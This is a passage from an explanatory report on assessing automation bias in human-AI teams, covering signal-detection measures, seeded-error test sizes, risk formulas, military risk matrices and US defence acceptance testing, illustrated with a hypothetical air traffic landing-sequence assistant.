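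Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.43, which means these people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a *c* of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to take the AI's advice in general.

A hypothetical team that follows 80 percent of correct advice and 66 percent of wrong advice also has a *d′* of 0.43, but its *c* is −0.63. It is as good as the first group at telling correct advice from wrong, yet it accepts more than three times as many of the AI's errors. An assessor who saw only *d′* would miss this difference.

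This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A team with low discrimination probably needs clearer evidence on the display or more time to examine it. A team that can tell good advice from bad but accepts too much of both may need a stricter rule for accepting advice. Berger and colleagues show that taking more advice tends to improve accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. But accuracy counts all errors equally, even though one collision at an airport is worse than a hundred late landings.

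*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction in terms of the losses that errors cause. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker on the same task and splits their loss into two parts, one from relying on the AI too much or too little and one from failing to tell cases apart. This approach suits high-stakes work better if the assessor can put a reasonable value on each kind of error.

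Signal detection formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 100 percent, which happens often in small tests. The version Berger and colleagues use also leaves out errors that the person and the machine share, because it counts only initial disagreements.

| Measure | Main use | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | Estimating how many bad recommendations get through | Whether operators would have made the same error alone |
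| Omission rate | Estimating how many events go unnoticed without an alert | Whether operators would have missed the event anyway |
| Correct-advice rejection rate | Detecting algorithm aversion | Whether the operator's own choice was just as good |
| Excess error | Estimating the harm that wrong advice adds | The total error rate, and the benefit of correct advice |
| RAIR and RSR | Finding out when advice changes people's minds | Errors that the operator and the system share |
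| *d′* and *c* | Separating poor discrimination from a general readiness to accept advice | The cost of each error; *d′* alone hides how many errors get through |

### Trust questionnaires

A questionnaire is much cheaper than a simulator, so a buyer may be tempted to ask operators how far they trust the system instead of testing them. One of the better-known questionnaires is IDA's Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). It has nine questions, four about how well people understand the system and five about how well they think it performs. Its developers, Wojton, Porter and colleagues, tested it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. The answers separated into understanding and performance as intended, and predicted scores on related psychological measures.

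That is evidence that TOAST measures an attitude, but not that it predicts behavior. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether it predicts behavior with 294 online participants who sorted pictures of full bullet cartridges and empty casings. Participants could sort the pictures themselves or use an automated helper that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time, and they lost points for errors. Their TOAST scores at the end did not correlate with how much they had relied on the helper.

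Questionnaires matched behavior more closely in another experiment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but their answers accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so.

Neither result settles whether a questionnaire can identify people who accept wrong advice, because it may be sensible to choose a helper that is right 90 percent of the time or to agree often with a good AI. The West Point trust scores are more direct evidence. They did not predict acceptance of wrong advice, though they came from a different questionnaire. The National Academies warn that more and more measures of trust are appearing before anyone has established how reliable and valid they are.

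Low scores on TOAST's understanding questions might still explain a test result, such as controllers expecting a fuel alert that the assistant could not give. The tester should ask such questions after the last case, because asking about trust beforehand could alert participants to the purpose of the test.

### Eye tracking and response times

Eye tracking can show that a controller never looked at the flight data before accepting a sequence, which is good evidence of weak automation bias. But it can't prove that a controller who looked at the data noticed the aircraft type. A log of opened windows is weaker evidence, because a controller can open a window without looking at it.

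Response times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the fastest controllers need four seconds to find and read an aircraft type, a controller who accepts the sequence after one second probably hasn't checked it, unless they had read the type earlier. A controller who takes ten seconds may have been checking, talking to a pilot or thinking about another aircraft. The tester should measure the minimum checking time separately, with controllers whose only task is to check.

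Unlike error counts, these measurements provide data on every case, including the many in which the assistant is right. But the tester shouldn't convert skipped checks directly into an error rate, because some controllers may have noticed the evidence another way.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose the airport wants to be 95 percent confident that controllers accept fewer than 10 percent of the assistant's wrong sequences. In the best case, they accept none during the test. If the true acceptance rate were 10 percent, the probability of seeing no acceptances in *n* independent seeded errors would be 0.9ⁿ. The tester needs enough errors to make this probability less than 5 percent:

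0.9²⁸ = 0.052

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

The test needs 29 seeded errors, and the airport can't make the claim if the controllers accept any of them. A test that allows one acceptance needs 46 seeded errors.

A good team can fail the smaller test through bad luck. If controllers' true rate of accepting wrong sequences is 5 percent, half the permitted rate, the probability that they accept none of 29 is only 23 percent. The test would need almost 200 seeded errors to give such a team an 80 percent chance of passing. The assessor should set the number of errors and the pass mark before the test, because adding cases until the team passes would invalidate the 95 percent confidence level.

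The 29 errors also support only one claim. To make that claim separately for trainees and experienced controllers, and for wrong sequences and missing alerts, the airport needs 29 errors for each of the four combinations, or 116 in all.

Waiting for the assistant to make its own mistakes would take far longer. If it is wrong in 1 percent of cases, it would need about 2,900 cases on average to make 29 errors. At one case every two minutes, that is about 97 hours in the simulator. The number of errors would also vary by chance, so nearly half of all tests of this length would contain fewer than 29.

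Stricter claims soon become impractical to test. Showing that the acceptance rate is below 1 percent takes 299 seeded errors with none accepted, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Sparrow and colleagues point out that defence engineers face the same problem with explosives, where the permitted probability of a catastrophe is typically less than one in a million. The engineers can't test for that directly, so they rely on analysis. An airport can similarly combine a small test of its controllers with evidence about the assistant's accuracy and any other safeguards.

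### Repeated trials by one person

The calculation assumes that the seeded errors are independent, but when the same person sees several, someone who catches one is more likely to catch the others. A controller who never opens the flight data will probably miss every wrong aircraft type, while one who always opens it may catch them all.

As an extreme example, suppose 10 percent of controllers never check the machine's output and the rest always do. A tester who shows 29 errors to one controller has a 90 percent chance of seeing none accepted, and may wrongly conclude that the team is safe. Showing one error to each of 29 controllers reduces that chance to 5 percent.

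If each controller sees several errors, the tester can estimate how many more are needed. Statisticians multiply the required number by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of seeded errors per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With three errors per controller and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6. The test then needs about 47 seeded errors instead of 29, or 16 controllers with three each. The value of ρ here is invented, and a tester would have to estimate it from a pilot study or from the test itself.

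A small airport may not have enough controllers. If 15 controllers each see one seeded error and none of them accepts it, the airport can claim only that the acceptance rate is below about 18 percent. It could recruit controllers from similar airports. If it instead gave its own controllers more errors, it would learn more about those 15 people but not much about their future colleagues.

The test should also include different kinds of errors. If all 29 controllers see the same wrong aircraft type, the result applies only to that mistake. They may do much worse with an error in the wind data.

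### When operators expect errors

Seeding errors saves time but makes errors much more common in the test than they will be at work. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, used an AI that was right 86 percent of the time, but they selected the reviews so that its advice was wrong in half of them. If a landing assistant's error rate is 1 percent at work and 20 percent in a test, each check in the test is 20 times as likely to find an error, and a sensible controller who notices this will check more.

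Noticing one error warns a controller to expect others, so only the first error noticed can test for the first-failure effect. People may also take more care when they know someone is watching. For both reasons, a test will probably underestimate how many errors operators accept at work. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because controllers who miss errors when errors are common are unlikely to do better when errors are rare.

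A tester can reduce the problem in several ways:

- Give each controller only one or two seeded errors, after a long run of correct recommendations. In the bullet-sorting experiment by Porter and Fealing, participants' reliance on the helper settled after about 15 trials on average, so the run should be at least that long. Months of real use may change it further.
- Spread the errors over several sessions, preferably within the simulator training that controllers already do.
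- Don't reveal a seeded error until the whole test is over, and ask controllers not to discuss the cases with colleagues who haven't taken part.
- Report the results for each controller's first seeded error separately. If controllers accept 30 percent of first errors and 10 percent of third errors, the 30 percent is probably closer to what will happen at work.
- Vary how often errors occur. If one group sees an error in every ten cases and another in every 50, a higher acceptance rate in the second group would suggest that the rate at work will be higher still.

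None of these methods reproduces a year of work without an error. Retesting the same controllers after they have used the system for some months would help, as long as the retest uses different errors from the first test.

### Seeding errors in live work

The most realistic test would plant errors in real work without warning, but doing this to a landing sequence would be indefensible. A controller might accept an unsafe gap between aircraft, endangering passengers who haven't agreed to take part. Even a controller who caught the error would lose time that might be needed for a real emergency.

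A safer option is to replay recent traffic in a simulator, or to have off-duty controllers work on a copy of the live radar picture with no connection to the aircraft. Planting some errors in live work may be acceptable where mistakes have no immediate effect, such as in screening medical images that a second doctor will read later. The organisation would then need a reliable way to remove every planted error before it affects anyone. That safeguard shouldn't depend on another person noticing the error, since the test measures whether people notice errors.

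Operators should also agree in advance to occasional planted errors, but telling them exactly when to expect one would defeat the test's purpose. The tester should explain the errors afterwards, and the employer should not use the results to punish anyone. Otherwise operators may check the machine obsessively during the test period, or reject good advice to be safe. Too many planted errors could also teach them to distrust a system that is usually right.

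Once the system is in service, the employer can study its natural errors without planting any. ARLIS recommends collecting data in the background, which doesn't disturb the operator. Each night, a program could compare the aircraft types that the landing-sequence assistant used with the official flight records and list every mismatch, along with what the controller did. The list must include mismatches that nobody reported, because incident reports leave out errors that no one noticed.

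## Estimating likelihood and rating the risk

Suppose a test shows that controllers accept 30 percent of the landing-sequence assistant's wrong recommendations. The risk depends on how often the assistant is wrong and what happens after a controller accepts a wrong recommendation.

### The risk formula

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a preprint, combine these quantities in one formula:

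Expected loss = *P*(F) × *P*(H | F, A) × *E*[S | H]

*P*(F) is the probability that the system fails on any one decision. *P*(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A. *E*[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs.

If loss occurs only when there is harm, the expected loss is the probability of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only after a failure, so the probability of harm is *P*(F) times *P*(H | F, A).

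The preprint scores the level of automation from 0 to 1, using the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures. A system that needs human approval scores 0.5 for authority. But the preprint has no rule for turning the overall score into a probability of harm, so an assessor can't work out that probability, *P*(H | F, A), from a description of the design.

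Srivastava and Sah prove that *P*(H | F, A) equals the probability that a failed output takes effect, provided that harm requires the output to take effect and always follows when it does. The landing-sequence assistant's output takes effect only if the controller accepts it, so the wrong-advice acceptance rate from a test with seeded errors can stand in for *P*(H | F, A).

At an airport, though, harm does not always follow. A light aircraft that flies too close behind a heavy one will usually land safely, and its pilot may notice the gap and break off the landing. The assessor therefore needs one more factor:

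Expected harm = *P*(wrong) × *P*(accepted | wrong) × *P*(harm | accepted) × average severity

This version still leaves out two kinds of harm, which the assessor should calculate separately. The first comes from missing alerts and should be calculated from the number of events that needed an alert, not the number of recommendations. If the assistant gives no alert for ten fuel emergencies a year and controllers miss 20 percent of them, they will miss two. The second comes from rejecting good advice, which the preprint excludes by assuming that harm requires a system failure.

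### Whether anyone has validated it

Nobody has yet validated the preprint's claims about automation against data. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it is correct whenever its assumptions hold, but establishing how much the probability of harm rises with automation requires evidence.

The preprint's main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty software. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million and the probability that a failure would cause harm at 0.9, then work backward from the loss to a failure probability of about 0.98. But $440 million was the loss on one day, not an average over many days. Srivastava and Sah could have found a failure probability to fit almost any loss, so the match is not evidence for the formula.

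Their recommendation doesn't follow from their figures either. They estimate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss by 83 percent and better testing by 90 percent, yet they conclude that the firm should have moved money from accuracy to oversight. The recommendation could still be right if oversight is much cheaper than testing, but they give no cost for the testing.

The value of human review depends on how often reviewers accept the AI's failures. In an invented example, a bank's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3 percent of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85 percent of failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. Human reviewers who catch 85 percent of the failures reduce that loss to $225,000. They cost $100,000 a month, so the bank's net gain is $950,000. If automation bias led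 them to catch only 40 percent, the loss would be $900,000 and the net gain would fall to $275,000.

To validate the framework, Srivastava and Sah propose collecting more than 500 incidents from several industries, at least 75 of them involving low automation, and having experts rate the level of automation in each. Researchers would also need to know how many failures people caught in time, which few organisations record. The framework is Bayesian, so an organisation can revise its estimate of *P*(H | F, A) as such records accumulate. An airport could start now by logging the errors its controllers catch as well as those they accept.

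### Sixty wrong actions

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 2 percent are wrong. Controllers accept 30 percent of the wrong ones:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 60 wrong actions

The supplier then offers a better model that is wrong only 1 percent of the time. Controllers come to trust it more and accept 60 percent of its errors:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 60 wrong actions

The new model makes half as many errors but is no safer, because people accept its errors twice as often. An assessor who combined the new error rate with the old acceptance rate would have predicted 30 wrong actions instead of the actual 60.

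These figures are invented, and the studies of automation bias don't show that acceptance doubles when errors halve. If acceptance rose only to 45 percent, controllers would take 45 wrong actions, and the new model would be safer, though by less than its accuracy suggests. Extra trust can cancel an improvement only up to a point, because controllers can't accept more errors than the assistant makes. If a model were wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, they could take at most 50 wrong actions, even if they checked nothing.

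Srivastava and Sah formally assume independence, meaning that the probability of failure doesn't depend on the level of automation. They admit that this can be false. Knight Capital's heavy automation, for instance, may have discouraged careful testing. The two landing models don't violate the assumption, because both have the same level of automation and the controller still approves every sequence. The formula also gives the right answer for each model if the assessor uses that model's own acceptance rate.

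The example contradicts a further claim, that an organisation can reduce either the probability of failure or the probability that failures cause harm without affecting the other. Srivastava and Sah call this clean separation the main analytical value of their framework, and their method for dividing a safety budget depends on it. The separation is doubtful for a system that people supervise, because improving the model can change how carefully they check it.

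The acceptance rate can also double without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose that 140 of the old model's 200 errors were obvious and controllers caught them all, while the other 60 were subtle and controllers accepted them all. If the new model eliminates 100 of the obvious errors, 40 obvious and 60 subtle ones remain. Controllers behave as before, but the share of errors they accept rises from 30% to 60%.

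To find out which explanation is right, the assessor can show the same seeded errors to two groups of controllers, one used to an assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time and the other to one that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the second group accepts a larger share of the errors, rarer errors have made controllers less careful. If both groups accept the same share, the new model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 30 and 60 percent requires about 42 controllers in each group, with one seeded error each. For rates of 30 and 35 percent, it would require almost 1,400 in each group, so a small test can rule out only a large change.

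The buyer should treat the acceptance rate as out of date whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the change is an improvement.

### Human reliability analysis

Before a system exists, an assessor can't test operators on it, so they may use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people will make errors. The nuclear industry uses these methods widely. The assessor starts with a base error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time pressure.

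Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, review one of the best-known methods, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). It has nine types of task, each with a base error rate, and 38 "error-producing conditions". Unfamiliarity with the task can make an error up to 17 times as likely, time pressure 11 times and boredom 1.4 times. These are maximum values, and the assessor judges how much of each condition applies:

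Factor = (maximum − 1) × share that applies + 1

Suppose the base error rate is 1 percent. Time pressure can multiply that rate by up to 11, and the assessor judges that 40 percent of the maximum time pressure applies, so the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. Distraction can multiply the rate by up to 4, and if a third of the maximum distraction applies, its factor is 2. The estimated error rate is then 1 × 5 × 2 = 10 percent. A colleague who judged the time pressure at 80 percent would get 18 percent for the same job.

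SPAR-H, a simpler method, starts with one base error rate for tasks that require thought and another for physical actions. It multiplies the relevant rate by a value for each of eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes.

Neither method appears to have a factor for reliance on automation. An assessor might try to fit it under SPAR-H's "ergonomics" or HEART's condition for a lack of independent checking, but those multipliers don't come from studies of people who trust a machine too much. The methods could even give a low estimate where the risk is high. An experienced operator with a clear display and a quiet shift would get favourable scores, although long experience of a machine that works well leads people to stop checking it.

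Bell and Williams added distraction and time of day to HEART and revised six other conditions, none of which concerns automation. It is risky to borrow multipliers such as theirs for distraction to estimate automation bias. Interruptions may well make errors in general more likely, but they did not increase the effect of wrong advice on the medical students in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

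The multipliers are also less reliable than they look. Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers and found only 180 with usable data. They judged 32 of the original 38 conditions fit for purpose, including some on which no new evidence had appeared. Williams invented HEART, and his company helped pay for the review. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* reports that the main SPAR-H documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and tries to supply that explanation. Factors can also overlap. For example, a shortage of time causes stress. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examines how this overlap affects the SPAR-H multipliers.

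An assessor who has a measured acceptance rate shouldn't multiply it by these factors. Multiplying a rate of 30 percent by 11 for time pressure gives 330 percent, which is impossible, and a test under realistic traffic already includes the time pressure. Human reliability analysis is more useful for other errors in the same job, such as a controller reading out the wrong flight number, and for deciding which working conditions to improve first.

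### The military risk matrix

Many organisations rate each hazard on a matrix of severity and probability instead of calculating an expected loss. One example is the matrix in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A negligible one costs less than $100,000 and causes no injury that leads to a lost working day. The probability levels run from frequent to improbable, with a separate level for hazards that no longer exist.

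| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

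To place the landing-sequence assistant on the matrix, we assume that every wrong action creates an unsafe gap and that one unsafe gap in 10,000 ends in a fatal crash. The assistant makes 100,000 recommendations a year for 20 years. At 60 wrong actions per 10,000 recommendations, controllers will create 12,000 unsafe gaps, and the airport can expect 1.2 crashes. A crash is catastrophic and likely to occur within those 20 years, so the risk is high.

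But the probability of a crash per recommendation is only 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.0001, or 0.6 in a million. The standard generally treats anything below one in a million as improbable, so an assessor who used this figure would rate the same risk as medium. "High" is the better rating because the table defines likelihood over the life of the system. A supplier's rating is meaningless without the period or number of uses it covers, and the standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions.

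The matrix is also too coarse to show most changes in automation bias. If controllers accepted 60 percent of the assistant's errors instead of 30, the airport could expect 2.4 crashes instead of 1.2, but the rating would be high in both cases.

#### Whether the matrix fits human-machine teams

CRUSER, a robotics research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, objects to using MIL-STD-882E for human-machine teams. Its short project description, *Beyond Human Error*, argues that commanders won't use advanced autonomy unless it is clear who is responsible for the behavior of machines and teams, and that current methods such as this standard "do not rise to this challenge". It adds that no method connects safety goals for a whole system to detailed requirements that engineers can verify, particularly when people and machines work together.

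CRUSER asserts this with little argument, but the sixty wrong actions support part of it. An assessor enters one probability for each hazard, but a controller's probability of missing an error can change with the model, the traffic and the time since the last failure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) identifies a similar problem, describing the available models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

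The standard partly addresses this criticism. It rules out assessing software by severity and probability alone, because nobody can estimate software's failure rate from historical data as they can for hardware. Instead, the assessor rates how much control the software has and combines this with severity to decide how much analysis and testing it needs. The standard also requires those running a program to consider users' knowledge and skills when looking for hazards, and to watch for changes in users and software after the system enters service. It does not prevent an assessor from recording automation bias as a cause of a hazard, with a measured acceptance rate as evidence.

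The rating for software control can give too much credit to human checks. Software gets less scrutiny if independent safeguards can catch its errors. For a catastrophic hazard, engineers have to analyse the code if the software controls equipment directly, but not if it only informs decisions and has several independent safeguards behind it. An airport might count the controller's check as one of these safeguards, but a controller who accepts 30 percent of the assistant's errors is a weak safeguard, and one who relies on the assistant to spot problems isn't independent of it. The airport should measure how well the check works before counting it as a safeguard.

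The standard's advice on remedies fits the evidence better, because training people about automation bias has had little success so far. It ranks design changes above warning devices, and warning devices above procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

The Pentagon may revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian standards. *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by DeLuca and Vega (2024), reports that a working group was considering these options and had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The briefing doesn't list the gaps, so it is unclear whether over-reliance is among them.

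### Reporting a range

A single figure such as 60 wrong actions looks more certain than it is. Suppose the airport checked 2,000 of the assistant's recommendations and found 40 wrong, and that 30 of 100 controllers accepted a seeded error. The 95 percent confidence intervals are then about 1.4 to 2.7 percent for the error rate and 21 to 40 percent for the acceptance rate.

Multiplying the two low ends together, and the two high ends together, gives a range of about 30 to 110 wrong actions per 10,000 recommendations. That range is too wide, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be that far off in the same direction. Accounting for this when combining the uncertainties narrows the range to about 40 to 90.

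This range covers only chance variation in the test. It doesn't allow for controllers being less careful at work, where the system's errors are rarer and nobody is watching. The assessor should therefore also report how many wrong actions would occur if controllers accepted every error, which is 200 at an error rate of 2 percent. If the airport could tolerate 200, it wouldn't need to rely on the controllers' checks.

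The estimate of crashes is far less certain. If experts can only put the share of unsafe gaps that end in a crash somewhere between one in a million and one in 10,000, the expected number of crashes over 20 years is anywhere from 0.012 to 1.2. Testing with more seeded errors would hardly narrow that range. The airport would do better to study what happens after an unsafe gap, and to report unsafe gaps and crashes separately so that the uncertainty about crashes doesn't hide what the test found.

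An overall figure can also hide the most dangerous situations. Suppose the 10,000 recommendations break down as follows:

| Situation | Recommendations | Wrong | Accepted by controllers | Wrong actions per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 9,000 | 90 | 18 | 2 |
| Storms | 1,000 | 110 | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 60 | 6 |

Storms account for 10 percent of the recommendations but 70 percent of the wrong actions. The airport could remove most of the risk by switching the assistant off in storms, if controllers can manage the traffic safely without it.

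Controllers accept 20 percent of errors in normal weather and about 38 percent in storms. The overall acceptance rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the share of errors that occur in each condition. A common mistake is to weight them by the share of recommendations instead. This gives too little weight to storms, where more than half of the errors occur, so an assessor would get a rate of 22 percent and predict 44 wrong actions instead of 60.

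### When only a ranking is justified

Assessors often have no acceptance rate from representative operators, perhaps because the system has not been built yet or too few operators can take part. Rates from other fields are a poor substitute, so assessors should rank the situations without assigning numbers to them.

Analysts can rank some risks without knowing exactly how likely they are. If the assistant gives the wrong aircraft type, the error is equally dangerous in a storm and in normal weather. But in a storm the assistant is at least as likely to be wrong and the controller has less time to check, so the risk in a storm must rank higher.

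Other pairs can't be ranked this way. A missed fuel emergency may be more likely to end in a crash than an unsafe gap, but unsafe gaps may be far more common. The two should share a rank unless the assessor has at least rough ranges for both and the ranges don't overlap. Turning the matrix's labels into scores from 1 to 5 and multiplying them wouldn't show which risk is greater, because the labels give only an order and not how much worse a catastrophic accident is than a negligible one.

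| Evidence available | What the assessor can report |
|---|---|
| The system's error rate on real cases, and a seeded-error test with representative operators under the job's workload | A range of wrong actions for each situation |
| The system's error rate, but no test with operators | The number of wrong actions if operators accept every error, and a ranking of situations |
| A hazard analysis and studies from other fields | A ranking of situations, with the reason for each position |

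Ranking situations by risk is enough to decide what to test first or where to add a safeguard, but it doesn't show that a system is safe to use, because even the lowest-ranked situation may be too dangerous.

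## Adding the assessment to defence acceptance testing

An estimate of how many wrong actions a system will cause is useful only if it reaches someone who can still change or reject the system. Officials in US defence programs already use test results at several points to help decide whether a system may proceed. They can consider an assessment of automation bias in the same decisions, without a separate approval process.

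Suppose the US Air Force wants the landing-sequence assistant for the air traffic controllers at its bases.

### What US guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a manual for government teams that test systems during development. It lists automation bias and algorithm aversion among its measures for the people in a human-machine team. It also includes failure to account for automation bias among the risks of machine learning.

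The guidebook supplies very little method for either purpose. The passages that name automation bias don't explain how to seed errors, how many operators to test or what acceptance rate is too high. They describe the measures for human-machine teams as "still evolving" and refer testers to research publications, including the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming*.

A more useful general principle in the guidebook is that a good test outcome isn't enough, because testers also need to know whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes a computer vision system that confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building happens to contain enemy fighters too. The operators may never learn that the system failed. A tester who scored only the outcome would count this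 as a success, although nobody caught the error.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gives more detailed advice in a 2024 guide to human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who use it. The US Department of Defense summarises the guide in its guidebook. The office asks testers to find out whether operators can predict what the system will do and know its limits, and how heavy their workload is in normal and abnormal conditions. It suggests combining behavioural tests, surveys and interviews, but notes that some of the survey scales still have to be developed. It also wants testers to assess training with representative personnel, not with engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

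Under the guide, testers should also measure operators' trust across operating conditions and compare it with the system's performance. This is a sensible start, but a team can do well on the comparison and still accept most of the system's errors. Suppose the assistant is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 70 percent of the time in fog, and controllers follow its recommendations at the same rates. Their reliance seems to match its performance. But if they can't tell good recommendations from bad ones in fog, they will also follow 70 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations in fog, 300 will be wrong and controllers will accept 210 of them. Controllers who could always tell the difference would also follow 70 percent of the recommendations, but accept no errors. To distinguish the two teams, a tester has to look at what they do when the system is wrong.

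Reliance is also hard to evaluate in a test that requires controllers to use the assistant, because a controller who accepts a sequence may only be following the test plan. Testers can reduce this problem by leaving the current tools in place and asking controllers to handle the traffic as they would at work. If the Air Force intends to make the assistant compulsory, the test should make it compulsory too, because this will affect how often controllers accept errors in service.

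Before either document appeared, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) had listed human-systems integration among the shortcomings in the Air Force's testing of AI.

The 2025 guidebook is an initial release and is expected to be updated as the technology and test methods change. It leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI for later editions and relies on a department instruction on testing that was still forthcoming. A program manager should therefore check which guidance is in force before writing any of it into a contract.

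### Testing how people and machines divide the work

Automation bias also depends on which decisions the designers give to the machine. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) propose testing this division of work, which they call the human-AI architecture, as part of the system. They argue that testers have concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits with its operators.

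The evidence comes from a simulation of an unmanned vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, and a human or an AI classifies the footage as clear or not clear. A human or an AI then chooses which road the vehicle should take, and the process repeats until the vehicle reaches its destination. The simulated AI is faster than the simulated human, but its performance varies more between types of terrain.

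Singh and Szajnfarber compared several human-AI architectures against an AI working alone and a human doing all the classification. In one, a human had to approve the AI's classifications. In another, the AI could overrule the human if it was more confident. A third gave the human a veto over the AI's choice of road, but let the vehicle continue if the human did nothing. The researchers varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of explosives, and how confident the human and the AI were. They measured how long the journey took and how many explosives the vehicle hit.

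The architecture, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. The result of combining a human with an AI sometimes fell outside the range between the human alone and the AI alone. Some architectures did much better or worse relative to others on a larger map, even with the same density of explosives and the same confidence levels. If real teams behave like this, testers at a small, quiet airfield could choose the wrong design for a large one.

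However, the humans were simulated, and the researchers gave them different rules of behaviour in different architectures. Where a human had to approve classifications, they became more willing to accept the AI's judgement after each correct one and more cautious after hitting an explosive. Where the human could choose to delegate to the AI, a run of "clear" classifications made them more suspicious. The first rule resembles growing complacency and the second is closer to the opposite, so a difference between these two architectures could come from the division of work or from the assumed psychology. Statistical significance doesn't settle which, since enough runs of a simulation will make even a small difference significant.

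The simulation supports the proposal to test architectures, but it can't show how often people will accept errors. It is most useful for narrowing down the options before real operators are available. For the landing-sequence assistant, the Air Force could simulate three versions: one that proposes a single order, one that offers several, and one that lets the controller set the order and warns of unsafe gaps. It could repeat the simulation with different assumptions about how quickly controllers stop checking. If one version did badly under nearly all the assumptions, the Air Force could drop it and test the others with controllers.

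### A task for each stage of US testing

Large US programs pass a series of decision points called milestones. Milestone A begins work to mature the technology, Milestone B begins full development and Milestone C allows limited production. After an operational test, officials decide whether to allow full production. Urgent purchases and software programs follow other routes, but the same five tasks can fit around their decisions about what to release.

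| Stage | Task for automation bias | Who does it | Evidence | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Set an acceptance criterion for the operator and system together | Program manager, with operators and testers | Hazard analysis, and operators' error rate with current tools | Which kind of system to develop |
| Test strategy | Reserve the people, simulators and data for a seeded-error test | Program manager, with the chief engineer and both test organisations | The number of operators and errors that the criterion requires | Whether to begin full development |
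| Developmental test | Find errors that operators miss while the design can still change | Government developmental testers | The system's error rate, checking times and small trials with operators | Whether to begin limited production and operational testing |
| Operational test | Run the full seeded-error test | Operational test agency | Results from representative operators under realistic workload | Whether to allow full production and wider use |
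| After fielding | Record accepted errors and retest operators | Program office and the units using the system | Service records and repeat tests | Whether to continue, restrict or withdraw the system |

#### Requirements

Major programs start with an analysis of alternatives, which compares the cost, schedule and performance of different ways to meet a need. This is the easiest time to ask whether the assistant should recommend an order at all. According to the US Department of Defense, testers can often judge whether a proposed way of using a system is feasible before anyone has chosen a machine learning design.

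Requirements that cover only the machine can encourage the wrong design. In the guidebook's hypothetical example, a contractor earns more if its chemical attack detector catches a higher share of attacks. The developers will therefore train the detector to avoid misses, and false alarms may become so frequent that nobody can use it. Similarly, a contractor whose pay depends only on the landing assistant's accuracy has no reason to spend money on making its errors easy to spot.

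The contract also has to give testers the access they need. The guidebook warns that standard contract language on "data" and "software" may not cover a model's training data or the model itself. The Air Force should also ask in writing for a log of what the assistant showed and what the controller did, and for a test mode in which testers can insert wrong recommendations and suppress alerts. Adding either after the contract is signed could be slow and expensive.

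#### Test strategy

US programs use a table called the Integrated Decision Support Key to list each major decision and the test data it requires. The program manager draws it up with the chief developmental tester, the chief engineer and a representative of the operational test agency. If the table includes the wrong-advice acceptance rate and the omission rate, all four know well in advance that the decision on full production can't go ahead without them.

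The strategy should also reserve controllers who take no part in the design, the hazard analysis or earlier trials. If every available controller has helped improve the assistant, the Air Force will have no one left for an unbiased test.

#### Developmental test

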